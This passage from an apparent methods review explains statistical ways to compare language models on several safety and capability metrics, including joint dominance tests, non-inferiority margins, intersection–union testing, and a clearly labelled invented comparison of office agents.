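The transformation fixes the direction, but high capability can still make up for poor safety. Suppose A always scores 1.0 for capability and 0.2 for safety, while B scores 0.7 on both. A's distance from the origin is 1.02 and B's is 0.99, so A dominates. A has the lower average score, but the distance formula squares the scores, which gives extra weight to very high ones. If the evaluator takes the square root of every score first, the distances become 1.10 and 1.18, and B dominates. Both choices satisfy the paper's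 conditions.

The paper's example has the same problem. Community A has a mean income score of 50 and a mean health score of 60, while B has 58 on both, and all scores are normally distributed with the same spread. A's income is lower by 8 at every percentile and its health is higher by only 2, so neither community dominates in the ordinary sense. After the transformation, the average-gap statistic rejects second-order dominance of B over A (p ≤ 0.001) but does not reject dominance of A over B. The paper presents this as greater sensitivity, but if income were a safety score, the less safe model would appear to win.

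An evaluator could penalize poor safety more by choosing a different weight, such as a smooth approximation of an output's lowest score, but the paper uses only the distance. A custom weight also requires the kind of judgment involved in combining the metrics into a single score. The theory assumes continuous scores, so pass/fail metrics need a small amount of continuous data mixed in to meet its conditions.

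### Choosing a method

Exact joint dominance is the simplest method when there are a few pass/fail metrics and many outputs. The violation ratio is useful when the evaluator also wants to know how large the shortfall is. GSD works well for a mixture of grades and measurements, or for a suite with dozens of data sets. The center-outward test is suitable only if distance from a fixed worst point measures quality, which is rarely true when safety is one of the metrics.

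| Method | Rows | Scales | Output | Dependence between metrics | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact joint dominance | Outputs | Order is enough | A, B or neither dominates | Can prevent dominance but not create it | None |
| Transport violation ratio | Many outputs | Meaningful distances on every metric | A ratio in each direction | Changes the size of the ratio | Scales, cost, tolerance, penalty |
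| Metrics portfolio of Nitsure and colleagues | Outputs | Order is enough | A ranking | Affects the combined score's distribution | Weights, pool of models |
| Pareto front of averages | Outputs or separate benchmarks | Meaningful distances | A set of models | Has no effect | None |
| GSD-front | Dozens of data sets or prompts | Any mixture | A set of models, with a test of membership | Matters mainly among ordinal metrics | Cardinal or ordinal labels, ε |
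| Center-outward test | Many outputs | Continuous, with distance from the origin as quality | A test in each direction | Affects the contours | Transformation, weight, penalty, τ |

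## Using joint and per-metric tests in a safety decision

Evaluators usually compare models to decide whether a new model A should replace the current model B, or which of several candidates to deploy. In both cases, they first need to know whether each model is safe enough to use, but a dominance test only helps them choose the best one.

### The case for each kind of test

A joint test gives one answer to a question that the evaluator can fix before seeing any results. Without such a question, a developer with many metrics can usually find a metric that makes its model look good. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, illustrates the problem with drug trials. If an ineffective drug counts as a success when it wins on any one of ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of a false win, it succeeds about 22% of the time.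 A joint test stops a developer from choosing the most favorable metric after seeing the results, although the developer can still influence the result through the choice of metrics, scales and tolerance.

Joint data also show which failures occur together. The FDA describes two ways to judge a migraine drug. A trial can require improvement in both the share of patients without pain and the share without their most bothersome other symptom, or it can count the patients who are free of both. As in the harmless/helpful example, a drug could increase both shares and still leave fewer patients free of both.

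With per-metric results, an evaluator can see where a model fails, set a limit for each kind of harm, and prevent high capability from making up for poor safety. The FDA warns of a similar problem with composite outcomes, such as one that counts heart attacks, strokes and deaths together. A drug could make the most serious event more common and still improve the composite outcome by reducing the others, so the FDA wants trial reports to give the result for each component.

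### A better model may still be unsafe

Dominance is relative, so a model can dominate a very dangerous rival just by being less dangerous. Gautam and colleagues compared two families of open models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on Norwegian safety scenarios. Borealis had the higher mean score at all four sizes, although its lead at the smallest size was within the variation between repeated runs. At the largest size it led by 6 points, but it scored only 43.7 out of 100, and 15.3% of its conversations received the most severe grade. Deciding whether to deploy it requires an absolute limit, such as a maximum rate of severe failures.

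Absolute limits also prevent gradual decline. If each new model may have a failure rate up to half a percentage point higher than the last, ten replacements could add 5 points without breaking the rule.

### What real safety profiles look like

Models that do well on average can still have serious weaknesses. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025 on prompts covering 10 kinds of risk. Contreras works for Aymara AI, whose software wrote the prompts and scored the responses. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, and no provider did best in every domain. Four of the domains show how much the scores varied:

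| Domain | Average of 20 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% | 45.5% |

Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest average, yet it broke the privacy and impersonation policy on more than half of the prompts, and no other model did better in that domain. Part of the reason may be that the policy treats imitating a public figure as a violation, while developers may see such imitation as satire. The usefulness of an absolute limit on violations therefore depends on how well the policy defines them.

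Readers cannot tell from the scores whether a model is useful, because the study does not measure helpfulness and counts refusals as safe. The scores are also imprecise, because each domain has only about 22 prompts. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5's privacy score is 10 out of 22, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 65%.

After correcting for multiple comparisons, Contreras found no significant difference between any two models, even the best and worst, which were 34 points apart. Contreras attributes this to having only ten domain scores per model. Another reason is that the test treats those scores as independent measurements, although every model faced the same domains, so it counts differences in difficulty between domains as noise.

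The published statistics allow a rough correction for this. Removing the differences between domains lowers the gap needed for significance from about 41 points to about 21. The best and worst models would then differ significantly, while the top six, which are within about 3 points of one another, would not.

### How evaluators report several safety metrics

Contreras publishes a grid of scores by model and domain, along with averages. Gautam and colleagues argue that evaluators should report scores, differences between models, rates of the most severe failures, and margins of error together. In their study, Borealis had a lower overall rate of severe failures than Gemma at every size but a higher rate in the language category at three of the four sizes, which a single ranking would not show.

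Neither study uses a joint dominance test. Some of the 2026 agent benchmarks described earlier count safe and unsafe successes separately, which gives readers part of the joint distribution. Rioux and colleagues ran a joint dominance test on language models, but their main experiment measured text quality, not safety.

### Non-inferiority margins

Two models may differ in safety even when a test finds no significant difference, because the sample may be too small to detect one. If two models each pass 20 of 22 prompts, the true pass rate of one could be 14 points lower than the other's. To show that model A is not worse than model B by more than an acceptable amount, the evaluator needs a non-inferiority test.

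The evaluator first sets a margin Δ, the largest acceptable loss on the metric. The null hypothesis is that A is worse than B by Δ or more. The evaluator concludes that A is non-inferior if the lower confidence limit for the difference is above −Δ:

$$\bar X-\bar Y-1.645\times \mathrm{SE}>-\Delta.$$

Here $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ are the two models' mean scores on the metric, and SE is the standard error of their difference. Suppose A is harmless on 97.8% of outputs and B on 98.0%, with a standard error of 0.2 points. The lower limit is −0.2 − 0.33 = −0.53 points, so A passes with a margin of 1 point but not 0.5.

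The multiplier 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false pass. Drug regulators usually allow 2.5%, as in the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which also covers tests of non-inferior safety.

#### Choosing the margin

The European Medicines Agency wants the margin to be based on the harm a loss would cause, and it strongly discourages changing the margin after seeing the data. If no feasible trial is large enough to rule out an important loss, researchers should say so rather than choose a margin that a feasible trial can meet.

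The agency also rejects using expected advantages elsewhere to justify a wider margin, but regulators can weigh those advantages against a modest loss once a trial has demonstrated them. A tolerance on a joint violation ratio instead lets gains offset losses automatically.

#### Checking that the test can detect a difference

A test that cannot distinguish safe models from unsafe ones makes every model look non-inferior. This can happen if the prompts are too easy or too hard. When Gautam and colleagues used a very strong "auditor", a language model that tries to provoke unsafe answers, the safe models all scored so low that the differences between them almost disappeared.

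A drug trial can check for this by including a placebo group, and an evaluator can do the same by including a model known to be less safe. Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. With suitable auditors and judges, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored higher than one of the modified version at least 89% of the time. An evaluation that cannot detect such a large difference should not support a claim of non-inferiority.

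### Requiring every metric to pass

To claim that A is non-inferior on every metric, the evaluator tests each metric separately and accepts A only if it passes every test. This is an intersection–union test, in which the null hypothesis is the union of the ways A could be inferior (A is unacceptably worse on privacy, or on misinformation, and so on).

*Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) shows that if a model must pass every test, and each test has at most a 5% chance of a false pass, the whole procedure also has at most a 5% chance of a false pass, without any correction for the number of metrics. Suppose A is unacceptably worse on privacy. A can pass overall only if it passes the privacy test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Requiring A to pass other tests as well cannot make a false pass more likely.

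The chance of a false pass is close to 5% when A is exactly at the margin on one metric and far better than required on the others. It is usually much lower when A is at the margin on several metrics.

Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colorfastness and flammability. A buyer can test each property without modelling how the properties depend on one another. These standards are absolute, and the same method works for absolute safety limits, non-inferiority margins, or a mixture of both.

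A safety decision can also require an improvement. In *Biomarker-guided duration of antibiotic treatment in children*, the plan for a trial of shorter antibiotic treatment, the new approach succeeds only if it is non-inferior on safety and reduces the time children spend on intravenous antibiotics. An evaluator could similarly require a new model to be non-inferior on every safety metric and more helpful.

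#### The cost in statistical power

A good model is more likely to be rejected if it must pass every test. The figures in the table are for independent metrics and a model that truly meets every requirement. The last two columns show what is needed for an 80% chance of passing overall.

| Metrics | Overall power if each test has 90% | Power needed per test | Prompts, relative to one metric |
|---|---|---|---|
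| 1 | 90% | 80% | 1 |
| 2 | 81% | 89% | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 59% | 96% | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 35% | 98% | 2.2 times |

Positive correlation between the metrics reduces the loss of power. The FDA does not accept more lenient tests, such as testing each outcome at 6% or 7% instead of 5%, to compensate for the remaining loss, because each outcome is essential to the claim.

*More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem* (Saikali and Berger, 1998) describes procedures that pass products more often without raising the maximum chance of a false pass above 5%. One of them, for two requirements, also passes a product if both p-values are in the same narrow band, such as 0.40 to 0.45. A model with p-values of 0.41 and 0.44 would therefore pass, while one with 0.001 and 0.06 would fail, which few safety evaluators would accept. The proof of the 5% limit also assumes that the two test statistics are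 independent, which is unlikely when they come from the same outputs.

The intersection–union test has two limitations that affect how an evaluator should use it:

- It controls the risk of a false pass for one candidate. If the evaluator tests several candidates and may deploy any that pass, the significance level needs a correction for the number of candidates.
- Tests on individual metrics ignore which failures occur together. The evaluator can add the rate of an important joint failure as another requirement.

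### An invented comparison from start to finish

All the figures in this example are invented. A company uses model B as an office agent and is considering replacing it with A, C or D. It runs each model once on the same 20,000 legitimate tasks and records whether the agent exceeded its permissions, whether it disclosed private data and whether it completed the task. The agent did not complete the task in any run with a violation.

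| Outcome of a run | B (current) | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, no violation | 60.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Incomplete, no violation | 36.7% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Permission violation only | 1.8% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Privacy violation only | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Both violations | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Before seeing these results, the company set the following rules:

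1. Each type of violation must occur in fewer than 2.5% of runs, and its rate must be less than 0.5 points above B's. The completion rate may be at most 3 points below B's.
2. Both violations must occur together in fewer than 0.5% of runs, because an agent that exceeds its permissions and discloses data can cause especially serious harm.
3. Among models that meet these limits, the company uses the plain-hinge violation ratio with a tolerance of 0.1.

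With three candidates, the company tests each requirement at 5%/3, or about 1.7%, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.13. It chose 20,000 tasks because a candidate exactly as good as B would then have about a 90% chance of passing the three comparisons with B, if the tests are independent. With 10,000 tasks, the chance would be about 50%.

The table gives upper confidence limits for the first four checks and the sample value for the violation ratio. The calculations treat the models' runs as independent, which is cautious if the models tend to fail on the same tasks.

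| Check | Requirement | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission violations | below 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Increase in permission violations over B | below 0.5 points | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Increase in privacy violations over B | below 0.5 points | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both violations in one run | below 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Violation ratio over B | at most 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

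All three candidates also meet the limits on total privacy violations and on completion.

#### Where the checks disagree

C fails the permission limits but does very well on the joint ratio. Its ratio is 0.03 over B, 0.06 over A and 0.09 over D, so a company that looked only at these ratios would choose C. C exceeds its permissions in 3.0% of runs, compared with 1.8% for A, but its 20-point lead in task completion offsets this in the joint ratio. The per-metric limits prevent a lead in task completion from offsetting a failure on permissions.

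D has exactly the same rates as A on each metric (1.8% permission violations, 1.4% privacy violations and 70% completion), so no per-metric test could distinguish them. The plain-hinge ratio is 0.5 in both directions, so it favours neither. D fails because the two violations occur together more than five times as often as in A, which the company can see only by counting the cases where both occur.

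The company's choice of which joint failure to count also affects the result. D has at least one violation in 2.1% of runs, compared with 3.0% for A. If a single violation were as bad as both together, D would be the safer model.

A is the only candidate that meets all the limits, so the company tests it jointly against B. A dominates B in the sample, since the two models have the same rate of runs with both violations and A has a higher share of runs in every other upper set. Sampling error is very unlikely to overturn almost dominance, because A's true shortfall would have to be about 1.1 points for the ratio to reach 0.1, and the standard errors of the differences in violation rates are only about 0.1 points. The company can therefore replace B with A if it finds no other reason not to. As the European Medicines Agency says of drug trials, passing a non-inferiority test does not settle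 the overall balance of benefits and risks.

A model can meet every limit without being clearly better than the one it would replace. Suppose A completed only 59% of tasks, with the same violation rates as before. It would still meet every limit, but the ratio would be 0.77 for A over B and 0.23 for B over A, so neither would almost dominate. A would have 0.3 percentage points fewer violations, counting the two types separately, and complete 1 percentage point fewer tasks. Replacing B would then make sense only if the company judged that avoiding one violation was worth more than about 3.3 completed tasks.

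### What a report must state

Readers can check a dominance claim only if the report includes:

- The exact model versions, settings and test dates, and any connection between the evaluator and the developers.
- What each row of scores represents, how the evaluator chose the prompts, the number of prompts and runs, and how the analysis handled missing scores.
- Every metric the evaluator measured, including those left out of the joint test, with its direction, scale and judge.
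- The absolute limits, non-inferiority margins, tolerance and significance level, with evidence that the evaluator fixed them before seeing the results.
- The cost function, any values of β and λ, and the exact hinge ratio as a check where the calculation is feasible.
- The violation ratio in both directions with confidence intervals, the number of bootstrap resamples, whether they kept each prompt's rows together, and any correction for multiple comparisons.
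- The result on each metric with its margin of error, and the rates of important joint failures. With a few pass/fail metrics, the count for every score vector lets readers recompute the ratio themselves.
- How the verdict changes under other reasonable scales and tolerances.
- Evidence that the evaluation can detect a model known to be less safe.
- The claims that the result does not support. Gautam and colleagues include universal safety, legal compliance and complete coverage of hazards.
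- The code and the table of scores. Contreras withheld most of the prompts so that developers could not train models on them, but an evaluator can publish scores under anonymous prompt numbers without revealing the prompts.
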